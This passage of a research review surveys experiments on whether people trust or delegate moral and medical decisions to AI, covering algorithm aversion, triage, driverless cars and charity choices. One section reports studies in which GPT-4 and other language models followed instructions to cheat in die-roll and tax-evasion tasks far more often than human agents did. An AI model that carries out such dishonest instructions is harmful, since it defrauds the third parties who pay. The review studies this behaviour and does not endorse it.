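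In the second test, each participant rated the permissibility of only one decision-maker, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent. All participants had read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. This time, the higher success rate made no significant difference to the ratings. The machine with a 95 per cent success rate scored 2.63 and the doctor with a 75 per cent success rate scored 2.94, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

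Bigman and Gray think the results differed because the machine's advantage was more obvious to the first group, the only one that compared the two directly. The questions also differed. People choosing between HealthComp and Dr Jones may have thought about which would do better for Jason, whereas people rating permissibility may have thought about who has any right to decide. Dr Jones's score did not rise significantly with a better record either, so the permissibility questions may be a poor measure of the effect of ability.

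None of these studies tested value similarity. Participants did not say how they would weigh paralysis against a 5 per cent risk of death, and they had little information about how HealthComp weighed them. They also judged hypothetical decisions and did not delegate any of their own.

### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

Three years earlier, Dietvorst and colleagues had shown that people also reject machines when no moral question is at stake. Their participants did delegate, though only for small sums. In the first study, 361 people at a university laboratory forecast how successful past business students had been compared with their classmates. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, a second saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their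 own forecasts or the model's in ten further cases, at a dollar for each forecast close enough to the truth. Those who chose the model could not overrule it.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though it was more accurate than they were. Among participants who saw both their own practice forecasts and the model's, their own errors were about 15 per cent larger. Seeing the model's forecasts also made people less likely to choose it in two studies in which they ranked American states by airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make practice forecasts, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, people who had seen the model do better were still significantly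 less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts.

Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people without practice and 2.49 among people who had only watched the model. People's confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after making forecasts and seeing the errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Disappointment may have contributed, since people with no practice in the larger airline study expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it ranked only 6 correctly.

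Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that a little control made people much more willing to use a model. In their experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. They read that a statistical model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. This rose to 76 per cent among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could adjust the forecasts moved them by less than 5 percentiles on average.

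Participants who could change the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model. Some may have chosen the adjustable model because they expected a blend of their own judgement and the model's to beat either one alone. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because in a further study people were as likely to use the model when they could adjust it only slightly as when they could adjust it more.

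A decision to operate is yes or no, so a doctor can't adjust it by 10 percentiles. The nearest equivalents are a veto or the final say, as in the arrangement that 64 of Bigman and Gray's 100 participants preferred. Both get people to use the machine more by letting them delegate less of the decision to it.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite of algorithm aversion. It occurs when people give more weight to an algorithm's judgement than to a human's. In the crowd-counting experiment from the previous section, for example, participants relied more on the algorithm than on other people's guesses. Dietvorst and colleagues also found signs of appreciation, since their participants had more confidence in the model than in human forecasters before they saw its forecasts.

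Differences between the tasks could explain much of the conflict. One is whether people have seen the algorithm fail, which was enough to make them use the model less in the forecasting studies. Another is whether people keep the final say. The people counting crowds did, as did the British general practitioners who saw a cancer risk calculator's estimates, but some participants could not change the maths forecasts.

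People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. A crowd of strangers is less attractive than an experienced doctor or oneself. Participants in the forecasting studies seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own, though this compares separate experiments.

Accuracy is also easier to accept as a reason for using an algorithm when a question has a right answer. A photograph contains a definite number of people, whereas a parole decision involves retribution and rehabilitation as well as the risk of another crime. However, Bigman and Gray did not include a comparable non-moral decision, and they acknowledge that people might have rejected the machine there too. The next section covers experiments in which people prefer to hand an unpleasant decision to a machine so that they don't have to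 make it themselves.

The experiments by Bigman and Gray and by Dietvorst and colleagues predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Their participants imagined an "autonomous statistics-based computer system" or bet on a statistical model. People who now discuss personal problems with a chatbot may have different expectations of a machine's moral judgement.

### The same moral advice from a human or an AI

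More recent experiments have focused on moral advice, which leaves the decision with the person. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) gave British participants identical advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so participants were not reacting to the output of a real language model.

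The first study, with 1,008 people after exclusions, used dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one, people hiding from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother a baby whose crying would give them away. In another, somebody can redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one person. Participants first recorded what they thought was right. An adviser then either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, the characteristic utilitarian answer, or rejected it on the grounds that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

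Participants trusted the AI less than the human and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. They would also blame someone more for following the AI's advice than the human's. A second study with 1,030 people found the same three differences.

Participants gave their own answers before seeing advice that the experimenters had chosen, so the studies also measured how agreement affects trust. People trusted advisers who agreed with them much more. In every type of dilemma, agreement explained at least about four times as much of the variation in trust as whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Agreement raised trust in the AI about as much as trust in the human, so people still trusted an AI that agreed with them less than a human who did. These results support the idea that similarity increases trust, at least when similarity means giving the same answer to one dilemma.

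One reason may be that participants did not expect the agreement to last. People who agreed with an adviser's recommendation were less confident that they would agree again when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human. Somebody who delegates future decisions to an AI needs to know how it will rank competing goals in situations neither of them has faced. A single agreement is weak evidence of this for a human adviser too, but participants treated it as stronger evidence when the adviser was human.

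Participants trusted advisers less for giving utilitarian advice when it recommended a killing as the means of saving others, as with the baby, but not when the death was a side effect, as with the gas. Disagreement with the advice explained some of this difference, because fewer people favoured the sacrifice when it was the means. When agreement was taken into account, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both cases.

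The second study added dilemmas about helping strangers, such as whether to give money to a charity that would save many distant children or towards a guide dog for a child at the donor's son's school. Participants again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but in these dilemmas their disagreement with the advice explained the difference. In the dilemmas about killing, they trusted the utilitarian adviser less even after accounting for disagreement, and this remaining penalty was larger for the human adviser than for the AI. Participants were also less surprised by utilitarian advice from the AI, which may be why they held it less against the AI.

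In *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a University of Kent summary of this work, Everett argues that trust in an AI depends on both its accuracy and whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) cites a supporting study of 20 AI systems, in which ratings of both performance and morality predicted how much people trusted the systems.

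The preference for human advisers also appears outside Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. Yet participants tended to shift their own moral judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties instead of consequences. In an earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues, which Myers and Everett describe, real advice from ChatGPT also changed whether people accepted pushing a man to his death to save others. The advice had the same effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or a human adviser.

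## Experiments in which people hand a machine the decision to be rid of it

Bigman and Gray's participants judged whether machines should make decisions about patients, prisoners or military targets, but did not face such decisions themselves. People who do face a moral choice may welcome a machine because it can spare them from having to choose. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 people such a choice in two online studies run from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. More people delegated the choice when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person.

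### A choice between one child and seven

Participants read about two charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, ranks among the best places to donate. If they did nothing, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation to buy a mosquito net for one child. They could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, which would buy vitamin A for seven children. Malaria and vitamin A deficiency both kill young children, so participants were choosing whose risk of death to reduce. The researchers actually made the chosen donation for about one participant in ten. The choice did not affect participants' pay.

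Before choosing, participants could press a button to delegate. Some could delegate only to an AI and learned nothing more about it. Others could delegate only to another participant, drawn at random, whose own choice would then count for both of them. People who kept the decision had 20 seconds to make it. Those who delegated never found out which charity received the money.

Participants did not agree on the right choice. In the first study, most of those who decided for themselves favoured the seven children, but in the American part of the second study 65 per cent left the money with the malaria charity. In the first study, 68 per cent of participants called the choice morally significant or very significant.

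The first study had 800 participants, mostly students. The second used samples of 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans chosen to represent their countries, and made the donation hypothetical for some participants. The table shows how many people delegated.

| | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| First study, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second study, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
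| Second study, imaginary donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

The preference for the AI did not differ significantly between the two countries or by age, gender or ethnicity. In half of the first study, participants decided which of two donation vouchers to destroy. Hüholt and Szech expected more people to delegate this choice between two losses, but found no significant difference.

Hüholt and Szech tested whether people avoided the human delegate because they did not want to burden a stranger. In an experiment with 592 more Americans, they told some participants that the other person had already chosen and would not have to do anything. This made almost no difference. The share who delegated to the human was 11.6 per cent with the reassurance and 11 per cent without it, compared with 18.6 per cent who delegated to the AI.

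At least 70 per cent of participants in every condition kept the decision. An AI was a more popular delegate than a random stranger, but most people may still not have wanted a machine to decide. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people become more accepting of AI when they have to make the decision themselves, but they did not ask a separate group of onlookers to judge the same choice. The weaker human alternative could explain much of the difference from the results of Bigman and Gray, who compared their machine with a doctor, a colonel and an expert committee. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also let people turn down every AI that would act for them, and a later section gives the results.

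### The case for responsibility as the motive

Hüholt and Szech argue that participants delegated to escape responsibility, and that an AI gave them a better excuse than a stranger did. A stranger is no more likely than they are to know whether one child's mosquito net matters more than seven children's vitamins, so asking one is hard to justify. Participants may have felt that if a human had to decide, it should be them. An AI might conceivably be better at such choices, and since nobody can easily check, a person who wants to avoid choosing can believe that it is. Economists call such ambiguity moral wiggle room, because it lets people act in their own interest and still think well of themselves.

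The comparison between real and imaginary donations supports this account. A real donation carries more responsibility, and it raised delegation to the AI by about 4 percentage points and lowered delegation to another participant by about 5, widening the AI's lead from 5 points to 14. But slightly more than half of that increase came from people becoming less willing to delegate to another participant, which the researchers had not predicted. People also preferred the AI when the donation was imaginary, so real responsibility isn't necessary for that preference.

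Participants also rated the AI's ability on a five-point scale, using statements such as "AI can make good moral decisions". Those who could delegate to the AI rated it 2.81 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, so having an AI available for a real decision must have raised the ratings. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raised their opinion of AI to justify using it. A less cynical explanation is that people think harder about what a tool can do when they have a real use for it. The effect was small, and the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

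Ratings of responsibility are weaker evidence than they first appear. Participants rated how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and how far they had a moral obligation to decide. When they could delegate to another participant, people who did so scored 0.76 points lower than people who kept the decision. When they could delegate to an AI, the gap was about one point. But two-thirds of the difference between these gaps arose because people who kept the decision scored higher when they had turned down an AI than when they had turned down a person. People who delegated scored almost the same in both cases, about 3.1 with the AI and 3.2 with the human. Hüholt and Szech also acknowledge that people who already feel less responsible may be the ones who delegate.

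The reasons participants gave in the first study suggest that they were not trying to avoid responsibility. The percentages Hüholt and Szech report can be converted to numbers of people, since 400 participants could delegate to the AI and 400 to a human.

| Reason for delegating | To the AI (68 people) | To another participant (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | 30 | 1 |
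| The choice was difficult or they had no clear preference | 22 | 14 |
| To hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |
| Too little information | 7 | 5 |

Nearly the same number of people in each group said they wanted to hand over responsibility. The AI's advantage came mostly from people who expected it to choose better. They may have been deceiving themselves about their reasons, as the theory of moral wiggle room implies. If so, their stated reasons can't be evidence for or against the theory.

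Participants who expected a better decision had no evidence for it. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated the strangers to whom few people wanted to delegate. Its inputs included how participants weighed cost-effectiveness against the number of people affected. If the researchers gave it the delegator's own answers, it may have tended to choose as the delegator would have. Participants knew none of this, nor whether the AI favoured one child or seven, so they had no basis for believing that it shared their values.

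Telling participants how the AI worked would directly test whether they delegate because its abilities are ambiguous. If they do, learning that it copies other participants should make them delegate less. Hüholt and Szech expect information about an AI to increase delegation by building trust, so they describe the preference they found as a lower bound. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the idea that people delegate because of ambiguity.

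Indifference is unlikely to explain why people delegated the choice. Somebody who didn't care about either charity would presumably have found the choice easy, but in the second study, 41 per cent of people who found it very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy.

### A delegate with no intentions of its own

Delegating to another person carries the risk that they will use the power for themselves. In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) start from evidence that people delegate too little because delegating means giving up power and control. They found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human, because an AI does not seem to have intentions of its own that could lead it to betray them. If a colleague loses your money, you may wonder whether he was careless with it because it was yours, but you are unlikely to feel betrayed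 by an AI that loses it.

Bigman and Gray had traced people's refusal to let machines make moral decisions to a closely related belief, that machines lack a complete mind. Suppose the night doctor from the opening section suspects a colleague of giving intensive-care beds to his own private patients. She fears a selfish decision-maker, so she may prefer the AI because it has no private patients and no interests of its own. The family of the 75-year-old man may also believe that the AI has no mind, but object to it because they fear it would be indifferent to what happens to him.

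Believing that machines are mindless may therefore encourage delegation when people mainly fear betrayal, but not when they mainly fear that the delegate won't understand what is at stake. Betrayal is a serious concern when the delegate could profit at the delegator's expense, as with an investment. It matters much less in a decision about surgery on an injured child, where the surgeon gains little by choosing badly and people want somebody who understands the stakes.

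The fear of betrayal doesn't explain the results from Karlsruhe well, because the other participant had nothing to gain from sending money to one charity instead of the other. Participants also rated the extent to which an AI can think, plan, feel compassion and experience guilt. People who delegated tended to give higher ratings than people who did not, and this difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. If they had chosen the AI for its lack of a mind, they should have given lower ratings. However, the ratings did not measure whether participants thought an AI has interests of its own, which is the belief that matters for betrayal. A person can believe that an AI is able to plan and still trust it not to want the money.

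### Advice that makes a hard decision easier

An AI may relieve people of some of the burden of a decision even when they still make it themselves. Schelble and colleagues (2026), in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, compared AI and human advisers in ethically hard decisions. People with AI advisers reported less stress and felt less responsible, but they judged that the AI advisers performed worse than the human ones.

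So a doctor could find an AI's advice comforting while thinking that a colleague's would be better. If she chooses her advisers by how she feels afterwards, she will return to the one she considers less competent. The lower stress might come from feeling less responsible, but it could also have a social cause. A doctor who rejects a senior colleague's advice has to tell him that he is wrong about a matter of conscience and then keep seeing him at work, which she doesn't have to do with an AI. That would explain the lower stress but not why people felt less responsible for the decision.

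Another experiment found no such relief. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) gave people moral recommendations from a human, an AI, or an AI that explained its reasoning, and compared these groups with a control group. The researchers had expected recommendations, especially reasoned ones from an AI, to create inner tension. But the source of the recommendation made no significant difference to how demanding people found the task, and positive mood fell by similar amounts in every group. With only about 80 people in the analysis of mental load, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured effort and mood rather than responsibility, and people can feel less responsible for a decision even when it takes just as much effort.

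### Delegating a lie

People who want to do something wrong have another reason to avoid responsibility. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. The studies used the die-roll task, in which participants see a die roll and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Delegating this task spares people from telling the lie themselves, rather than from a hard moral judgement, because the honest answer is obvious, unlike in the choice between charities.

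Some participants reported their own rolls. Others had an AI report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as reporting a 2 as a 6. They could choose to train it on data from a previous player who had been honest, one who had sometimes cheated or one who had always claimed a 6. Or they could set a goal on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

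| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| AI following their rules | about 75% |
| AI trained on data they chose | about half |
| AI pursuing a goal they set | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral distance. People cheated most when they never had to spell out the lie. Honesty still fell by 20 percentage points when people gave the machine rules, even though cheating then meant writing, for example, that a 2 should become a 6. Having the machine carry out the lie therefore seems to make cheating easier even when the person has to specify the lie completely.

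The differences between the three kinds of instruction are harder to interpret. A scale that runs from accuracy to profit puts honesty at one end of a trade-off, which makes compromise more likely. If only the extreme setting for accuracy counted as honest, people choosing at random would have been honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent, which is about the share the researchers found. Participants weren't simply choosing at random, since between a third and a half cheated as much as possible, but the scale probably accounts for some of the very low rate of honesty.

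Much of the effect may also come from delegating at all, whether to a machine or a person. In later studies, participants wrote free instructions for either a large language model or a human agent, and the researchers found only some evidence that people had more dishonest intentions when writing for the AI. The agents differed far more in how often they complied. When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied in 42 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 93 per cent. In a tax-evasion game, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Most of the humans refused even though they stood to earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. Three other models of that period, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also complied more often than people did. The most effective safeguard was to add to the user's instructions an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task, though the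 researchers doubt that such bans could work on a large scale.

These results make a delegate without intentions of its own less clearly appealing. The human agents who refused to cheat put their own values above those of the person instructing them, which is a kind of betrayal from that person's point of view. GPT-4 did what its user wanted far more reliably, so a user who wanted to cheat would have been right to trust it to do so, at the expense of whoever was paying.

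### How far avoiding responsibility explains the results

Outside these four cases, there is evidence that people do delegate to AI to escape responsibility. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) in which participants considered layoffs at a fictional company. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating to an AI was relief from responsibility. In some conditions, the people who would be affected by the decision preferred a human decision-maker. Managers may therefore want to delegate layoffs to an AI against the wishes of the employees who could lose their jobs.

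The study by Schelble and colleagues best fits the motive of avoiding responsibility, because people felt less responsible with an AI adviser even though they thought it performed worse. But it doesn't show that people seek AI advice in order to feel less responsible. In the Karlsruhe study, avoiding responsibility may explain why some people delegated at all, but their stated reasons make it a less convincing explanation of why they preferred the AI.

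Candrian and Scherer's findings can be explained without a wish to avoid responsibility. A manager may be happy to answer for a decision and still prefer a delegate that can't betray her. In the die-roll studies, participants wanted money, and feeling less responsible would have made it easier to cheat for it. Paying participants the same amount whatever number the AI reported would help separate these motives, because anyone who delegated only to cheat more comfortably would no longer have a reason to delegate.

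The wish to avoid responsibility can also lead people to prefer a human adviser. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* examines whether people choose an adviser partly by how easily they can offload responsibility, apart from how competent the adviser is. A doctor who follows a consultant's advice can later blame the consultant, who can be made to answer for it. An AI cannot lose its licence or apologise to the family, so it may be the worse choice for a doctor who mainly wants somebody to share the blame.

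### Whether observers blame the delegator less

People who feel less responsible after delegating a decision may still be held responsible by others. In the Karlsruhe experiment, nobody was going to punish participants for their choice of charity, so they mainly had their opinion of themselves to protect. A doctor whose patient dies, by contrast, may have to explain herself to a family, an employer or a court.

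Hüholt and Szech cite Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), who found that third parties punish a person less for a selfish outcome if that person delegated the decision to another human. The evidence on delegating to machines is mixed. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) found that people received less punishment for a bad outcome after delegating the task to a machine than after delegating it to a human. But Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. Both findings could hold if observers disapprove of the decision to use a machine but blame the machine when it fails.

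Advice from an AI seems to offer the person who follows it no special protection from punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had behaved selfishly or generously after receiving advice. When somebody followed selfish advice, observers placed slightly more of the responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7. That difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation between observers, which was about 26. Observers did not punish people any less for following a human's selfish advice than for following an AI's. The people being judged still made the choice themselves, so the result doesn't contradict the lighter punishment that Feier and colleagues found for full delegation.

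People also judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. According to Hüholt and Szech, Dong and Bocian (2024) found that people assign more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. A doctor who lets the AI assign the bed may sincerely feel that the choice was not hers, yet hold a colleague responsible for doing the same.

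## Doctors and driverless cars: believing that the machine shares one's priorities

The participants in Karlsruhe who delegated their donation to an AI did not know whether it favoured one child or seven. Other researchers have told people what a machine's priorities are and then asked how much they trust it. Most of these experiments concern cars or medicine, and their hypothesis comes from the theory of salient value similarity, which was about trust in people and institutions.

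### Cars with the driver's own goals

Verberne, Ham and Midden of Eindhoven University of Technology studied adaptive cruise control, which can take over a car's accelerating and braking. Participants ranked energy efficiency, speed, comfort and safety as driving goals. They then read about a system with either the same ranking or the reverse, and trusted it more when its ranking matched their own.

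Including safety made this result hard to interpret, because a driver who put safety first might distrust a system that put it last simply because it sounded dangerous. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment without the safety goal, in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*. Sixty-one participants ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed, and then read about three systems. One only told the driver when and how hard to brake or accelerate. Another braked and accelerated itself and told the driver what it was doing. The third did the same without telling the driver anything. Some participants read that all three systems shared their ranking, and the others read that all three had the reverse ranking.

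Participants rated the systems' trustworthiness at 4.40 out of 7 when the goals matched and 3.95 when they did not. Matching goals accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation between participants. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The evidence on acceptability was firmer. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants rated the matching systems at 0.58 and the others at −0.10, and matching goals accounted for 12 per cent of the variation.

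How much the system took over affected trust more than whether it shared the user's goals. Averaged over both groups, the system that only gave information scored 4.78, the one that acted and explained itself scored 4.10, and the one that acted silently scored 3.65. The drop from the first score to the last is more than twice the effect of shared goals.

Each description showed the participant's ranking alongside the system's, so the match was hard to miss. The experiment included no system whose priorities were unknown, so it can't show whether shared goals raised trust or opposite goals lowered it. A buyer is also unlikely to meet a car whose priorities are exactly the reverse of her own.

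These participants only read descriptions. In another set of studies, Verberne and colleagues had people play a game with a virtual agent, an animated figure on a screen. For each of ten routes, players could plan it themselves (the safe option) or let the agent plan it (the risky one). Some agents copied the player's head movements a few seconds later, while others replayed the previous player's movements. People handed over more routes to the agents that copied them. The game measured delegation rather than stated trust, but copying a player's head movements is no evidence of an agent's skill at planning routes or of its priorities.

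Verberne and colleagues later combined several kinds of similarity in *Trusting a virtual driver that looks, acts, and thinks like you* (2015). In a driving simulator, 111 people met a virtual driver that either resembled them or didn't. They trusted the similar one more, both before and after it drove them. But in an investment game in the same study, people did not wager significantly more with the similar driver, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars*. Because looks, behaviour and thinking all varied together, shared thinking might not have contributed to the higher trust in the simulator.

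### Machines that make the same moral choice

A passenger may care more about whom a car would hit in an emergency than about how much fuel it saves. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2020), in *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, tested whether people trust a driver more when it shares their moral choice. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants first said whether they preferred to save the larger number (the utilitarian choice) or to stay on course because swerving would mean deliberately harming somebody (the deontological choice). They then read that an autonomous car or a human driver had made the same choice or the opposite one, and rated their trust in that driver.

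The table gives the results of these three experiments and two later ones, as Yokoi summarises them in a Japanese doctoral thesis, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* (roughly, "what determines trust in self-driving cars").

| Dilemma | Participants | Majority preference | Effect of a match on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits five people ahead, or swerves into one | 128 students | Swerve (about 80%) | Higher |
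| Car hits five people ahead, or swerves into a woman and baby | 71 students | Stay on course (about 80%) | Little difference |
| The same | 196 students | Stay on course (about 60%) | Little difference |
| Car hits two people ahead, or swerves into one | 270 students | Swerve (about 70%) | Higher |
| Triage AI treats one patient already in hospital, or two who arrive later | 605 graduates | Treat the first patient (about 80%) | Higher |

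In the first three experiments, a match seemed to raise trust only when the shared choice was utilitarian. But the experiment with 71 students had only about 18 people in each of its four conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Yokoi and Nakayachi repeated the dilemma about the woman and baby with 609 graduates (*Trust in autonomous cars*, 2021) and found that both kinds of match raised trust. Yokoi concludes that the effect is general but may vary with the scenario.

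The triage experiment comes closest to the night doctor's problem with the intensive-care bed. Participants trusted an AI more if it made the choice they would have made, whether that was to treat the patient already in hospital or the two who arrived later. Yokoi and Nakayachi controlled whether the AI agreed with each participant, so these experiments can support a causal claim.

In the earlier experiments, people who preferred the deontological choice trusted the car less than a human driver, even when it made that choice. In the larger replication, participants thought that the car could not feel sympathy for its potential victims, and a mediation analysis linked that belief to lower trust. Someone who wants to spare the baby may be moved by pity as much as by a rule against deliberate harm, so she may not believe that a car that spares the baby shares her concern. Bigman and Gray's participants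 also objected to machines that could not feel.

Yokoi doubts that manufacturers could make much use of the effect. Most participants wanted the car to swerve when swerving would hit one person, but to stay on course when swerving would hit a woman and her baby, so a designer who knew a customer's answer to one dilemma would not know her answer to the next. A car that promised always to save the larger number would disappoint most participants in the second dilemma, even though it would please most of them in the first.

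### An AI that knows which treatment the patient wants

The Japanese experiments on medicine began earlier, with Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018), *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust in artificial intelligence*. Participants imagined being treated by an AI or a human that either shared or did not share their view of how treatment should proceed. In the first study (165 people), a shared view raised trust in both, but people still trusted the AI less than the human. The second study (139 people) mostly reproduced these results.

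In *Artificial Intelligence Is Trusted Less than a Doctor in Medical Treatment Decisions* (2020), Yokoi, Eguchi and colleagues asked 415 people to imagine having an examination and receiving a prescription from either a physician or an AI system. Participants trusted the AI less than the doctor, even when it had learned which treatment they wanted and suggested that treatment.

The two results are compatible, since a match in values can raise trust in an AI without raising it as high as trust in a doctor. Myers and Everett found the same pattern with moral advice. Yokoi and colleagues examined perceived care as well as value similarity, and care may be what the AI lacked. A patient could accept that the AI has recorded her wishes correctly and still doubt that it cares what happens to her.

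An AI that suggests whatever the patient wants can also give bad medical advice. If she wants an antibiotic for a viral infection, it will wrongly suggest one. Her wishes are a better guide when two treatments are both defensible but demand different things of her, such as when one offers a longer life and the other fewer months in hospital.

### The fear of being treated as an average patient

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offer another explanation for patients' reluctance, which they call uniqueness neglect. This is the concern that an AI is less able than a human to take account of a patient's own characteristics and circumstances. Across their experiments, people were less likely to use healthcare provided by an AI and were willing to pay less for it.

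In several further studies, Longoni and colleagues tested whether people resist medical AI because of uniqueness neglect, the concern that it will overlook what is distinctive about them. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and in a mediation analysis uniqueness neglect helped to explain the resistance. Three changes removed the effect of uniqueness neglect: presenting the AI's care as personalised, asking about care for somebody else, and having the AI support a human provider's decision instead of replacing it. These manipulations are stronger evidence for the explanation than the mediation analysis.

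If people worry less about uniqueness neglect when the patient is somebody else, a doctor may be more willing to delegate her patient's diagnosis than the patient would be. She might think of him as one of many people with chest pain, while he wonders whether the machine can record that his pain began after a fall and that his father had the same thing.

Uniqueness neglect differs from a clash of values. An AI might have all the relevant facts about a patient and still put survival above comfort when she would not. Another might put comfort first, as she does, but overlook her allergy to the usual painkiller. Patients may not separate the two worries, because someone who expects an AI to treat her as average will also expect it to assume her priorities are average.

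Longoni and colleagues' success with personalised care seems to conflict with Yokoi and colleagues' finding that an AI that had learned a patient's wishes still earned less trust than a doctor. This may be because the experiments personalised different things. Tailoring care to a patient's body and history addresses the fear that the AI will miss something, whereas suggesting the treatment she wants only shows that it has noted her preference. The studies also measured different outcomes, and people may be willing to use a service that they trust somewhat less than the alternative.

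### Whether competence outweighs shared values

Better performance may not be enough to overcome patients' reluctance to use AI. Longoni and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to differences in performance between providers when AI was involved. *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?*, a plain-language account of the research from the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that people preferred a human even at a greater risk of a wrong diagnosis or a surgical complication. The procedures ranged from skin-cancer screening to pacemaker surgery.

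A large enough advantage in accuracy or cost can still persuade patients to choose AI over a human. Pezzo and Beckstead, in a commentary on the experiments, asked whether resistance to AI was an absolute rule or one consideration among several. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had only ever claimed the latter. In a "compensatory" decision, a strength can make up for a weakness. Bigman and Gray's participants behaved this way when they compared Dr Jones directly with a machine that made far fewer mistakes.

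Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a larger experiment in the United States that tested how much an AI's competence mattered to people compared with several safeguards. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University surveyed 3,000 adults in December 2024. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary visits to a doctor's office in which AI helped with the diagnosis, and chose one from each pair. The visits differed in six features, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the system and how good its training data were. Each person evaluated 12 visits, for a total of 36,000 observations.

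The AI's performance had the largest effect. Describing the AI as at least as good as a medical specialist raised the probability that people would choose a visit by up to 32.5 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for having a clinician present. The size of the gap depends on the levels the researchers compared, since performance could vary from modest to better than a specialist, whereas a clinician was either present or absent. Every visit also involved AI, so the choices show which kind of AI care people prefer but not how many would have preferred care without AI.

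These tasks had right answers, because the patient either had the disease or didn't. A more accurate AI is therefore better for every patient, whatever her priorities, so it makes sense for accuracy to come first. The result may not apply to deciding whether to begin a treatment that might add a year of life but would leave the patient too ill to enjoy it.

The six features did not include the AI's values either. A clinician in the room might reassure patients partly because they expect her to understand what matters to them, but they might equally want someone to catch errors or take responsibility for them. In the Michigan experiment, competence therefore outweighed a human presence, but it was not compared with shared priorities. Yokoi acknowledges a similar gap in the research on cars, because none of those experiments compared a moral match with safety or driving accuracy.

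Twyman and colleagues varied accuracy and shared values separately, but with human advisers. Researchers could run a similar test with a triage AI. They could describe its forecasting record and how it ranks urgency against years of life, vary the two independently, and ask people whether they would let it assign a hospital bed. They could then work out how many extra correct forecasts would make up for a difference in priorities.

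Even then, people would be responding to an accuracy figure that somebody gave them, and they are poor at judging accuracy themselves. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, reports that participants in one study could not tell doctors' answers to medical questions from a language model's. They preferred the AI's answers overall, and rated its low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

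### When the doctor forms her own view first

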